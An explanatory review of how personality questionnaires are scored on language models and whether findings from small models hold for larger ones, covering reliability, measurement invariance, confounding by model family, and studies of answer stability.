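# Do personality test results from small language models hold for larger ones?

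## What do personality tests measure in a language model?

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In recent years psychologists and computer scientists have given these models the personality questionnaires that people take, and have reported the results as scores on the same traits, such as extraversion and neuroticism. Most of these studies use models small enough to run on a university's own hardware. These models often have about 8 billion parameters, which are the numbers a model learns, and are called "8B" models for short. Readers often take a trait score from an 8B model as a fact about language models in general, including the far larger systems that most people use.

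Whether a score carries over to larger models depends partly on what the score measures. In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) list six criteria for a personality trait in psychology. It is internal, stable over time and consistent across situations, differs between individuals, influences behaviour, and summarises that behaviour well. They object that researchers frequently give models Big Five tests without asking whether these assumptions hold. Taken literally, a model's trait score summarises the answer options it produces in response to certain prompts (input texts), and any stronger reading needs separate evidence. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) adopt this literal reading in *Large language model psychometrics*, a systematic review of the field. They define a "construct" in a model as a systematic pattern in its outputs and make no claim about an inner state.

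### The questionnaires and their scoring

Most of the tests cover the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The *Big Five Inventory (BFI)* (John and Srivastava, 1999) measures them with 44 short statements that complete the phrase "I see myself as someone who...". The respondent rates each statement from 1 ("disagree strongly") to 5 ("agree strongly").

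The IPIP-NEO is much longer, with 300 statements, 60 for each trait. The respondent rates how accurately each one describes them. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) used it as the main test for 18 models, with the BFI as a cross-check. The IPIP-NEO's items are in the public domain, and Kajonius and Johnson provide the scoring key in *Supplementary materials to "Assessing the structure of the Five Factor Model"*. Free access is convenient for researchers, but it also makes it more likely that the items were in a model's training text.

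The Short Dark Triad has nine statements for each of three socially aversive traits: Machiavellianism (calculated manipulation), narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement) and psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness). One Machiavellianism statement is "Most people can be manipulated."

The BFI's neuroticism score is the average of a model's answers to eight items, after reversing those where agreement indicates low neuroticism. For example, agreeing with "gets nervous easily" raises the score, while agreeing with "remains calm in tense situations" lowers it. The calmness item is therefore reverse-keyed, meaning its answer is subtracted from 6 to flip the five-point scale. If a model answers 2 to the nervousness item and 4 to the calmness item, the 4 becomes 6 − 4 = 2, and the two items average 2.00, a fairly low neuroticism score. Without the reversal, they would average 3.00, the midpoint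 of the scale, even though the two answers are consistent.

### Two ways of collecting answers

Before a model produces any text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Researchers can use these probabilities directly by presenting one item with its rating scale and comparing the probabilities of "1", "2", "3", "4" and "5" as the continuation. If these are 5, 15, 20, 50 and 10 per cent, the model's answer is 4. The full distribution also shows that the weighted average is 3.45 and that half of the probability lies on other answers.

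Serapio-García and colleagues scored Google's PaLM models in this way. For models whose probabilities they could not read in full, they used constrained decoding, which restricts the output to the permitted answers and so preserves the same way of choosing between them. They presented each item in a separate prompt so that no answer could influence the next.

The other method is to have the model write a response and read the answer from it. This is closer to what an ordinary user sees, and it works with any chat service, including closed ones that don't provide option probabilities. Researchers have to make more decisions, though. They can have the model choose the most probable token at every step, which in principle gives the same text each time, or draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how varied the draws are. They can present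 the items one at a time or all in one prompt, in which case each answer becomes part of the input for the next. They also need a rule for when the model writes a paragraph of explanation or declines to answer.

Scoring a model by its option probabilities and scoring it by its generated text can give different results for the same item. For example, "4" may be the most probable of the five digits while the most probable token overall is "As", the first word of a refusal. The two scores are therefore different measurements, even for the same model and questionnaire.

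### Default and simulated profiles

A model's default profile is the set of trait scores it gets when the prompt assigns it no persona. A simulated profile is the set it gets while playing a person described in the prompt. Someone studying how a chatbot presents itself to its users needs the default profile, while someone using a model to stand in for survey respondents needs simulated profiles whose scores fit the people described.

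Serapio-García and colleagues gave the model simulated profiles even when they assigned it no trait. Before each item, they placed one of 50 short self-descriptions, mostly about hobbies, family and work (one includes "I like to garden"), and told the model to answer to match it. Combining the 50 descriptions with five introductory phrases and five wordings of the rating scale gave 1,250 versions of the test. Ye and colleagues describe this as treating one model as a population, with each prompt standing in for a participant. Other researchers treat the model as a single individual and check whether its answers stay consistent when the items or their layout change slightly.

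Evidence about a model's default profile does not settle questions about the profiles it produces when assigned personas, or vice versa, though this difference is easy to overlook when comparing studies. A model could play an anxious student and a placid farmer convincingly, and so produce excellent statistics across a thousand personas, while its default answers changed with every rewording. Another model could give the same agreeable answers whatever persona it was assigned.

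### Reliability

Reliability is the consistency of a test's scores. Lin (2027) distinguishes three forms in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models. Internal consistency is agreement among the items for one trait, test-retest reliability is agreement between repetitions of the same test, and parallel-forms reliability is agreement between versions of a prompt that mean the same thing.

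The usual statistic for internal consistency is Cronbach's alpha:

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right)$$

Here *k* is the number of items, σᵢ² is the variance of item *i* across respondents, and σ_X² is the variance of the respondents' total scores. If the items are uncorrelated, the variance of the totals equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. The more the items rise and fall together, the more the variance of the totals exceeds that sum, and the closer alpha gets to 1.

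A small invented case shows the calculation. One model answers the two neuroticism items under four personas:

| Persona | Gets nervous easily | Remains calm (answer) | Remains calm (reversed) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardener | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Truck driver | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Student | 4 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Musician | 5 | 2 | 4 | 9 |

The variance is 2.5 for the nervousness item, 1 for the reversed calmness item and 6.5 for the totals. Alpha is therefore 2 × (1 − 3.5/6.5), or about 0.92. If the personas who agreed that they get nervous had also agreed that they remain calm, the raw calmness answers would be 2, 2, 4, 4. Reversing them would give 4, 4, 2, 2, so the totals would be 5, 6, 6 and 7, with a variance of only 0.5. Alpha would then be −12. A negative alpha indicates that, even after reverse-scoring, answers to items meant to measure one trait tend to vary in opposite directions.

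Alpha can be calculated only when total scores vary between respondents. If a model gives identical answers on every run, the total variance is zero and alpha is undefined. This is one reason researchers use personas, which also change what alpha measures. In research on people, alpha measures how consistent a questionnaire's items are with one another across many individuals. Serapio-García and colleagues instead calculate it across many prompts to one model.

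Alpha also rises with test length. If items vary equally and their average correlation is only 0.2, the BFI's eight-item neuroticism scale would have an alpha of 0.67, and the IPIP-NEO's 60-item scale would have an alpha of 0.94. Serapio-García and colleagues therefore also report Guttman's lambda 6 and McDonald's omega, and rely on omega as the one that test length does not affect.

### Validity and two kinds of bias

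A test may give consistent scores without measuring the trait it is named after. Validity is the extent to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of that trait, and psychologists look for several kinds of evidence. Convergent validity means that the score correlates with another test of the same trait, as IPIP-NEO extraversion should with BFI extraversion. Discriminant validity means that it correlates much less with tests of different traits. Criterion validity means that it relates to outside measures as theory predicts. For example, agreeableness should correlate negatively with aggression.

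Serapio-García and colleagues used 11 further psychological tests, on subjects such as aggression and personal values, for the criterion check. The same model answered these tests, so even a perfect result would show only that its questionnaire answers are consistent with each other, not what it does in other tasks.

Lin argues that validity belongs to an interpretation of scores, so an interpretation that is valid for people is not automatically valid for other respondents. On the causal account of validity that Lin draws on, a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists in the respondent and changes in it produce changes in the score. A person who agrees with "I worry about the future" has a future and a self that persists into it, but someone would have to establish what the equivalent is for a model. Comparing scores between groups, whether people and models or small models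 and large ones, also requires measurement invariance, meaning that the test relates to its trait in the same way in both groups.

Response bias is a tendency to choose one end of the scale, or one option label, regardless of the item's content. A model with this bias might answer 5 to everything, or favour "A" even after researchers reorder the options. Reverse-keyed items help to expose the bias. For example, a model that answers 5 to both neuroticism items has agreed both that it gets nervous easily and that it remains calm. But these items don't remove the bias from the scores, because questionnaires include them unevenly. A model that answered 5 to all 44 BFI items would score 4.20 on openness, where two of the ten items are reverse-keyed, and 3.22 on agreeableness, where four of the nine are. These scores could be mistaken for a personality profile, even though the model's answers didn't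 depend on the items' content. The same model would score 5.00 on the Short Dark Triad's Machiavellianism scale, which has no reverse-keyed items.

Social desirability bias is a tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good, so it depends heavily on the content of the item. The model's answers are that it does not get nervous (1) and that it remains calm (5, which becomes 1 after reversal). These answers are consistent, so reverse-keyed items cannot reveal the bias. Lin warns that the bias can even raise alpha, because items correlate when the answers to all of them shift in the favourable direction. A test can therefore have high internal consistency while measuring little beyond how favourably a model describes itself.

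### Size, training and access

A model's size usually means its total number of parameters. Here, models under 15 billion (15B) parameters are small, those from 15B to 100B are mid-sized and those over 100B are large. The total can mislead for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B has about 47B parameters but uses about 13B per token, so it is mid-sized by its total and small by its active count. Serapio-García and colleagues classify models by active parameters. The total determines how much memory a model needs, while the active count largely determines how much computation each token takes.

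The effect of size is easiest to study within a model family, a set of models from one developer and generation that differ in size but share most of their training. PaLM came in 8B, 62B and 540B versions, one in each size class. Meta's Llama 2 came in 7B, 13B and 70B versions, so testing the whole family still doesn't cover the large class.

A model's test results depend on its training as well as its size. A base model has learned only to continue text, so it may well follow a questionnaire item with another item, though researchers can still compare the probabilities of the answer options. An instruction-tuned model, the kind the public mostly uses, has been further trained to follow requests, often with human judgements of which replies are better. That training can affect both how well the model keeps to the answer format and how it describes itself. Comparing a small base model with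 a large instruction-tuned one therefore mixes the effects of size and training.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, run the model on their own machines and keep the same version indefinitely. A closed model is available only through its developer's service or partners, and the developer may replace the version behind a name, so careful researchers record the dated version they used. Frontier models, the most capable at a given date, are usually closed, and their developers seldom publish parameter counts. Researchers often have to infer which of these models is larger from price, speed or a product name such as "mini".

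## What would it take for a finding to carry over from small models to large ones?

A study of an 8B model can produce several findings about one trait, and a larger model may share only some of them. Suppose the 8B model scores 3.9 out of 5 on an agreeableness questionnaire. This is a finding about the level of a trait score. Researchers then reword the prompt in twenty ways and the score moves by less than 0.1, which is a finding about its stability. Across several hundred personas, answers to the agreeableness items correlate with each other but only weakly with answers to the extraversion items, which is a finding about the structure of the answers. Personas with higher scores also write politer replies to an angry customer, so the score is linked to behaviour. Finally, the researchers train the model further on friendly conversations and the score rises by half a point, which is the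 effect of an intervention.

None of these five findings guarantees another. A 400B model might answer just as consistently when questions are reworded, but average 4.6. It might also average 3.9 while its answers no longer group by trait. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of 37 models as stand-ins for survey respondents, ten models matched the human structure fairly well, but no better than chance would produce. The extra training might barely change the score of a model that already averages 4.9, because the scale ends at 5.

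Tests of knowledge show the same kind of split. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) tested models on exam questions in 91 languages and in English translation. On questions whose answers don't depend on the region, larger open-weight models were more accurate. But the researchers found no reliable evidence that the accuracy gap between English and the original languages narrows with size. Results from the small models alone would have underestimated the larger models' accuracy, though as far as these data show they would have given roughly the right gap.

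### Measurement invariance

Comparing trait scores between small and large models assumes that the questionnaire works in the same way in both. Psychologists make this assumption precise with a model of how a respondent answers a single item:

$$x = \tau + \lambda\theta + \varepsilon$$

Here *x* is the answer and θ (theta) is the respondent's level of the trait. The loading λ (lambda) is how much the answer changes when the trait rises by one unit. The intercept τ (tau) is the expected answer when θ is zero, and ε (epsilon) is everything else that affects the answer. For a language model, θ can stand for whatever systematic tendency the items share.

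In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) use this model to explain measurement invariance, taking their definition from the psychometrician William Meredith. A test is invariant if respondents with the same θ have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. In symbols, F(x | θ, g) = F(x | θ) for every group *g*. Full invariance is hard to satisfy, so researchers usually test for three grades of it in order of strictness.

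Configural invariance means that the same items go with the same traits in both small and large models, though the loadings may differ in size. If it holds, researchers can say that the questionnaire divides answers into the same traits in both, but they cannot compare numbers between them. If even configural invariance fails, researchers cannot compare scale scores at all, as *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* explains for a health questionnaire.

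Metric invariance adds the condition that each item has the same λ in both groups. A one-unit rise in the trait then changes the answers by the same amount in both groups. This allows researchers to compare covariances and regression coefficients, according to *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, a study of human values in European survey data. For example, they could compare how strongly agreeableness predicts polite replies in an 8B and a 400B model, but they still couldn't tell which model is more agreeable.

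Scalar invariance also requires the same τ, and only this grade permits comparing average trait levels. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) sets this standard for comparisons between models too. For ordered answer options such as 1 to 5, the equivalent is threshold invariance, which means that respondents in both groups move from one option to the next at the same trait level.

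A difference in intercepts can make two models with the same amount of a trait appear to differ. Suppose that a small and a large model both have θ = 0.5 and λ = 0.8 on some item, but τ is 3.0 in the small model and 3.6 in the large one. Ignoring ε, the small model answers 3.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 3.4 and the large model answers 3.6 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 4.0. A researcher who assumed that both intercepts were 3.0 would calculate θ = (4.0 − 3.0)/0.8 = 1.25 for the large model, which is two and a half times its true value.

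Now suppose a persona raises θ by one unit in both models. The answers rise to 4.2 and 4.8. Both increase by 0.8, because τ cancels out when the earlier answer is subtracted from the later one. If the large model's λ were 0.4, the same change in θ would raise its answer by only 0.4, and the persona would seem to work half as well.

Intercepts can differ because of response bias. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, represent this bias as a constant that each model adds to every answer, whatever the item's content. A bias of 0.6 towards the top of the scale would produce the gap in the example. It would cancel out of the trait score on a scale with equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items, but would raise the score by the full 0.6 on a scale with no reverse-keyed items.

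An intervention can also change τ. For example, training on friendly conversations might make a model more likely to agree with statements of all kinds. Its agreeableness score would then rise on a mostly forward-keyed scale even if θ stayed the same. Researchers who saw the same rise in models of two sizes therefore could not conclude that the training had changed the trait in either.

The five claims therefore need different kinds of evidence before they can carry over:

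| Claim | What the small and large models must have in common |
|---|---|
| Level of a trait score | Loadings and intercepts |
| Stability | The same test and the same rewordings. Stability of the raw answers requires no assumption about a trait |
| Structure of the answers | The pattern of loadings, which is what a configural test examines |
| Link to behaviour | Loadings, and a measure of behaviour that works alike at both sizes |
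| Effect of an intervention | Loadings, and intercepts that the intervention leaves unchanged |

Sühr and colleagues warn that even between language models, invariance "cannot be taken for granted". In their example, the same knowledge test may indicate general ability better in one model than in another, because developers fine-tune models to different degrees and on different data. The argument applies at least as well to personality items, since developers deliberately train their models to adopt a certain manner.

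Testing for invariance is also harder with models than with people. Estimating λ requires respondents who differ in θ, and a single model without a persona may hardly vary. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*. Even at higher temperature settings, the answers varied too little for a factor analysis until the researchers assigned personas or fixed the answer to the opening question. An invariance test between a small and a large model is therefore likely to rely on simulated profiles, and its result may not hold for the models' default profiles.

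### Why the effect of size is hard to isolate

Even with an invariant test, a difference between a small and a large model may have nothing to do with size. Large models in a typical sample are also newer, come from different developers and have had more elaborate tuning. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) used one small model, ChatGLM3-6B, and several large ones, DeepSeek-V3/R1 and GPT-4o, to explore how size affects the stability of traits. The large models also differ from the small one in developer and training data, so the comparison cannot show that the number of parameters caused a difference in stability.

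The differences between families can be larger than the differences between sizes. On the questions that Romanou and colleagues put to models in the original languages, the 4B version of Google's Gemma 3 answered 45.1 per cent correctly. Apertus, an open Swiss model, scored 38.0 per cent at 8B and 38.5 per cent at 70B, while Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 34.7 per cent at 8B and 54.5 per cent at 70B. A researcher who tested only Apertus would have concluded that size hardly matters, and one who compared Gemma's 4B model with Apertus's 70B model would have found that smaller is better. These scores measure knowledge, which one would expect to improve with size. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) also found differences between families when it measured how well models keep a simulated person's values stable across conversations. The Mixtral, Qwen, Mistral and GPT-3.5 families were more stable than Llama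 2 and Phi.

Tuning can also reverse an apparent size effect. Serapio-García and colleagues found that reliability rose with size among the chat versions of Llama 2. But it was acceptable to good in the 7B chat version and unacceptable in the 13B base version, so comparing only those two would suggest that reliability falls as models grow.

A difference between model families can produce a correlation between size and score. In an invented example, an older family scores 3.4 on a trait at both 7B and 70B, and a newer family scores 4.2 at both 30B and 400B.

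| Family | Parameters | log₁₀ of parameters in billions | Trait score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 7B | 0.85 | 3.4 |
| Older | 70B | 1.85 | 3.4 |
| Newer | 30B | 1.48 | 4.2 |
| Newer | 400B | 2.60 | 4.2 |

Size has no effect within either family. Yet the correlation between log size and score across all four models is about 0.55, and the best-fitting line rises by 0.34 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. The newer family has higher scores and, on average, larger models, so ignoring family makes the difference look like an effect of size. Pooling the families could also hide a real increase with size if the newer family had higher scores but smaller models.

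Comparing models of different sizes within a family removes most of this confounding, but some may remain because developers sometimes train the smaller models on the outputs of a larger one or give the largest model additional tuning.

### How many independent models are there?

Standard statistical tests assume that observations are independent, but language models often aren't, because many of them descend from the same few. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examined 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture. Six were base models trained from scratch and the rest were fine-tuned versions of those six, so they formed six separate groups. Models from different developers can also share an origin: the study confirmed that Miqu-70B, from the French company Mistral, was not independent of Meta's Llama 2 70B.

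Models of different sizes in the same family are also related through their training. Developers may train an 8B and a 70B model separately, so that neither inherits the other's parameters, but they use much of the same text and similar tuning for both. Meyer and colleagues count each size as a separate respondent because they consider the models distinct trained systems. The models do have distinct parameters, but a preference that comes from the developer's tuning will probably appear in both.

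How much this overlap matters depends on the question. For the average score of large models, a common approximation of the equivalent number of unrelated models is the number of models divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of models per family and ρ (rho) is the correlation between members of a family. If ρ is 0.8, ten models in five pairs provide about as much information as 5.6 unrelated models (10/1.8). Models from the same family are more useful for measuring the effect of size, because they can be compared with the family held constant, though each pair gives only one such comparison. The four models in the invented example give two, and both show a difference of zero.

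Asking the same few models more questions doesn't show whether a finding holds for other models. A researcher who runs a questionnaire 1,000 times on each of four models measures each model's score precisely but still has only four models. *A validity-guided workflow* therefore treats the model as the unit of analysis in studies that compare models. It recommends that researchers who test fewer than about five independent models describe the results for those models without generalising to others.

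Because large models are expensive to run and relatively few, the uncertainty about them is usually wide. The usual interval for a correlation *r* comes from the Fisher transformation:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error of } z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

With ten models and a correlation of 0.5 between log size and a trait score, Fisher's *z* is 0.549 and its standard error is 0.378. The 95 per cent interval for *z* runs from −0.19 to 1.29, which corresponds to correlations from about −0.19 to 0.86. The data are compatible with anything from a slight fall in the trait as models grow to a very strong rise. A correlation of 0.5 would need 16 independent models before the interval excluded zero.

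Failing to find an effect of size is therefore weak evidence that there is none. Meyer and colleagues correlated the strength of response bias with log size in 46 open-weight models, and the largest of the five correlations was −0.25. This was not statistically significant, but the interval runs from about −0.50 to 0.04, so bias could still decline substantially with size. The calculation also treats all 46 models as independent. The researchers also had ten proprietary models but considered them too few for separate inference.

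### Interpolation and extrapolation

A trend across tested models can support interpolation, which estimates scores at sizes between those tested. If a family scores 3.8 at 8B and 3.9 at 70B, a score near 3.85 is a reasonable guess for its 30B member, provided the trait changes gradually with size. Extrapolation, which estimates scores for models larger than any tested, also requires assuming that the trend continues.

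The open-weight models that Meyer and colleagues tested run from 1B to 70B parameters, a range of 1.85 tenfold steps. A 1,000B model is another 1.15 steps beyond the largest of them, a distance equal to more than 60 per cent of the tested range. Errors from extending the trend grow with that distance. In the invented example, the pooled line predicts 4.11 for the newer family's 400B model, only 0.09 below its actual score. For a 4,000B model of the same family, it predicts 4.46, while the family's own flat trend predicts 4.2.

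Statistical intervals for such predictions widen with distance from the data, but they assume that the fitted line has the right shape. A questionnaire score cannot keep rising in a straight line. On a five-point scale, a score of 4.2 at 7B that gained 0.3 points with each tenfold increase in model size would reach 4.8 at 700B and an impossible 5.1 at 7,000B. The trend must flatten at some point, and data from small models may not show where.

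Researchers cannot plot results from closed frontier models against model size, because those sizes are unknown. Romanou and colleagues left closed models out of their analysis of size for this reason. Researchers can still compare closed models as a group with open-weight models, but the difference reflects everything that separates the two groups, including tuning and release date.

The range of training methods among the tested models also matters, not just the range of sizes. A new 30B model falls between 8B and 70B, but predicting its trait scores is still extrapolation if its developer used training methods that none of the tested models had.

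## Do larger models answer more consistently?

Stability is the easiest of the five claims to compare across model sizes because it requires no assumption about an underlying trait. Larger models tend to answer more consistently, but how much more depends on what changes between runs of the test. Researchers can repeat an identical prompt, reorder the questions, reword them, or leave earlier answers in the conversation. A model that answers consistently under one of these conditions may not do so under another.

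### Reordering the questions

*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025; AAAI 2026) presents PERSIST, a set of stability tests for models from 1B to 671B parameters. The researchers gave each model the 44 items of the BFI and the 27 items of the Short Dark Triad, one at a time, and told it to reply with a single digit from 1 to 5. Each model answered the items in 250 random orders. In a separate test, the researchers used 100 rewordings of each question. They set the temperature to 0 in all but the reasoning tests, so the models always chose the most probable token.

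The order of the items can affect a model's answers only because each prompt also contains the earlier questions and the model's answers to them. The reordering test therefore measures how much a model's answer to one item depends on what came before it.

The researchers compared 23 models by size, 19 of which have fewer than 50B parameters. The other four are Llama 3.1 at 70B and 405B, Qwen2.5 at 72B, and Qwen3 at 235B, which uses only 22B of its parameters for each token. The researchers report 25 models in the abstract and 29 in the methods section, but they used their six DeepSeek, GPT-OSS and Claude models only in the reasoning tests.

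For each question, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the model's answers across runs. It fell significantly as model size increased (p < 0.001), but they still report values above 0.3 on the five-point scale for models above 400B. According to the methods section, Llama 3.1 405B is the only model that large in the size comparison, but the chart legends also list DeepSeek V3. Larger models did not assign higher probabilities to the options they chose, which was the measure of certainty for individual answers.

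If a model answered a question with 4 in 225 of the 250 orders and 5 in the other 25, its answers would have a standard deviation of 0.3. The effect on a trait score depends on whether the answers to different items vary together. If the answers to the eight neuroticism items each varied this much independently, their average would have a standard deviation of only about 0.11 (0.3/√8). If some orders shifted all eight answers towards higher neuroticism and others shifted them all towards lower, the standard deviation of the average could be as high as 0.3.

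Items that suit people better than programs do not seem to be the main reason answers vary. Tosato and colleagues rewrote both questionnaires for language models, for example changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", but the answers varied about as much as before (p = 0.29). Answers varied less when the models played a Buddhist monk or a teacher than when they played a plain assistant, and more when they played a person with schizophrenia. The researchers conclude that misaligned personas increase variability, but the change for their antisocial persona was not significant.

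### Conversation history, rewording and reasoning

Keeping earlier questions and answers in the prompt greatly increased the variability of answers in the 19 models under 50B parameters, but reduced it in the four models of 50B or more. The researchers used reworded questions in this test so that answers could vary even when the model saw each question alone. Across all 23 models, this effect on variability correlated with model size at −0.51 (p = 0.013).

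A researcher who had tested only models under 50B would conclude that steady answers require a fresh prompt for every item. That conclusion would mislead them about larger models, because fresh prompts made the answers of the four larger models less steady. Tosato, Lemay and colleagues reported an early sign of this reversal in *Personality at Scale*, a 2024 workshop paper on three model families.

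One possible explanation is that a larger model bases its later answers on its earlier ones, while the longer prompt mostly disrupts a smaller model's answers. The experiment doesn't test this. If this is right, the larger models' consistency partly reflects agreement with their own earlier answers, and is weaker evidence of how they would answer in a new conversation.

The researchers report p-values below 0.001 for both groups, but these are not strong evidence about large models in general. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares pairs of values and can't produce a two-sided p-value below 0.125 with only four pairs. The published value for the larger group must therefore come from comparing many questions within the four models, as the researchers did over the 71 items when they compared personas. This makes the effect fairly certain for those four models but doesn't show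 how many other large models share it.

Rewording the questions also affected the two groups differently. Compared with reordering the original questions, it added significant variability in the four larger models (p < 0.01) but not in the 19 smaller ones (p = 0.24). The evidence for a gradual trend is weaker here, as the correlation with size (0.39) fell just short of significance (p = 0.067). Qwen3 235B, one of the four larger models, wrote the rewordings, and two of the researchers checked and improved them. The result compares each model with its own variability under reordering, so it does not mean that larger models are less steady overall. But a researcher who worked only with small models might decide that shuffling the questions was enough and never test other wordings.

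Answers mostly became more variable when models used reasoning, which means writing out intermediate steps before answering. Tosato and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in Qwen3 models from 1.7B to 235B and in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, with fewer runs for the Claude models. They also compared DeepSeek V3 with R1, its reasoning counterpart, and varied the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS at 20B and 120B. Reasoning tended to increase variability in all of these families, so its effect, unlike that of history, has the same direction in small and large models.

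Reasoning also made the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models more certain of each answer, even as their answers became less consistent. The researchers attribute this to the model writing a different justification on each run, with each justification leading to its own conclusion. Chance may also add to the inconsistency. At the temperature of 0.6 used in these tests, a direct one-digit answer takes a single random draw, while a page of reasoning takes hundreds, any of which can change the final rating.

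### Extreme scores leave less room to vary

Lower variability in a larger model doesn't necessarily mean its answers are more settled. The larger models in PERSIST also had more extreme trait scores, and Tosato and colleagues warn that this may reduce variability through a ceiling effect. An answer already at the end of the scale can move in only one direction.

An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a model's leaning on an item varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the model picks the nearest option from 1 to 5. A model whose leaning centres on 4.0 gives answers with a standard deviation of about 0.65. A second model's leaning centres on 5.3, beyond the top of the scale, so about 91 per cent of its answers are 5 and their standard deviation is about 0.29. The second model's answers look more than twice as consistent, although its leaning varies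 just as much.

The highest standard deviation that answers on this scale can have, given their average *m*, is

$$\sigma_{\max} = \sqrt{(m-1)(5-m)}$$

On a scale of 1 to 5, the largest possible standard deviation is 2.0 when the average answer is 3 and about 0.62 when it is 4.9. A standard deviation of 0.3 is therefore 15 per cent of the maximum at an average of 3 and almost half of it at 4.9. Dividing each standard deviation by its maximum would give a fairer comparison between models with different averages. So would comparing small and large models only on questions where their average answers are similar.

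PERSIST doesn't include such a correction, so its data can't be used to tell how much of the gain in stability with size is a ceiling effect. Some evidence links averages and variability even among models of similar size. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested three models of 7B to 8B (Qwen-2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral) with ten sets of prompts each, and the spread of a trait's scores across prompts was clearly related to the trait's average. The ceiling explanation fits the history result less easily, because that test compares each model with itself. It would apply there only if history also pushed the larger models' answers towards the ends of the scale.

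### How much of the variation comes from the prompt?

A standard deviation shows how much answers vary, but not whether that variation is large compared with the differences a researcher wants to measure. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) measured both on the same scale in 13 instruction-tuned models from 0.6B to 14B parameters. They varied five components of the prompt: the persona, the wording of the persona description, the task instruction, the wording of the questionnaire item, and the symbols for the answer options, such as 1–5 or A–E. The personas were five different people, while each of the other four components had five versions meant to be equivalent. Combining these gave 5⁵ = 3,125 prompts for each item.

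Ideally, only a change of persona would change the answers. The researchers call any effect of the other four components a prompt artifact. To measure the effects, they read the probabilities of the five answer options and calculated the 1-Wasserstein distance between the distributions from two prompts. This distance is the least total movement of probability along the answer scale needed to turn one distribution into the other. If one prompt puts all the probability on 4 and another splits it equally between 4 and 5, half of the probability must move one step, so the distance is 0.5.

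They then calculated how much of the total variation in a model's answers each component explains, written *R*². From these shares they derived the artifact share of explained variation (ASV):

$$\text{ASV} = \frac{\sum_{k \in A} R_k^2}{\sum_{k \in A} R_k^2 + R_{\text{persona}}^2}$$

Here *A* is the set of four components that should not matter. If the persona explains 20 per cent of the variation and the other four together explain 30 per cent, the ASV is 30/50, or 60 per cent. The formula excludes the remaining half of the variation, which comes from interactions between components.

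An ASV above 50 per cent means that supposedly equivalent prompts account for more of the variation than the personas do. Staying below 50 per cent is demanding, because the formula compares four components combined with the persona component alone. If all five explained equal amounts, the ASV would be 80 per cent.

In the models under 1B, the persona had almost no influence on the answers. Its influence grew towards 14B, but even at that size the ASV exceeded 50 per cent for some BFI items. On the Short Dark Triad, the median ASV was between 80 and 100 per cent in most models. Increasing model size to 14B therefore reduced the inconsistency but did not eliminate it, and Schwager and colleagues judged none of the 13 models robust enough for the tests they ran.

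In most of these small models, changing the task instruction or the option symbols affected the answers more than rewording the persona or the item did. PERSIST always had its models rate items from 1 to 5 under the same standard instructions, so its results don't show how much the instruction and symbols affect larger models.

The overall trend with size also differed by family. The table gives the average distance between answers to equivalent prompts on the BFI, where a higher number means less stability.

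| Family | Average distance at each size |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 0.82 (1B), 0.68 (3B), 0.58 (8B) |
| Qwen3 | 1.05 (0.6B), 0.72 (1.7B), 0.60 (4B), 0.63 (8B), 0.58 (14B) |
| Ministral 3 | 0.50 (3B), 0.64 (8B), 0.59 (14B) |
| Gemma 4 | 0.54 (E2B), 0.64 (E4B) |

Larger Llama and Qwen models answered more consistently than smaller ones, while larger Ministral and Gemma models answered less consistently. However, the Gemma result is based on only two models, and Ministral's 14B model was slightly more consistent than its 8B model. A model may also answer consistently because it fails to process parts of the prompt. Schwager and colleagues found that some prompt components barely affected Llama-3.2-1B, and they attribute this to such a failure. If the same is true of the smallest Ministral and Gemma models, the larger ones may be less consistent partly because they respond to more of the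 prompt.

### Repeated tests of deployed models

Researchers who tested deployed models in 2026 mostly found stable scores. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave seven questionnaires, including a 50-item Big Five test, to nine models: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V3.2, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and Kimi-K2. Each model answered all seven five times in English and five times in Chinese. Most gave highly repeatable answers. The two GPT models were among the most consistent, and Kimi-K2 was less so. A classifier given only the item answers identified which model had produced them in 81 to 83 per cent of cases, against 11 per cent by chance.

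These results are compatible with PERSIST, because Shao and colleagues changed the prompts much less. They sent each item as a separate request, with the same wording and no conversation history, so the answers varied mainly because the models sampled tokens at random. In a second round two months later, they used slightly different instructions. The scores of the two GPT models changed little, while those of some other models shifted more, though updates to the models between the rounds may have contributed.

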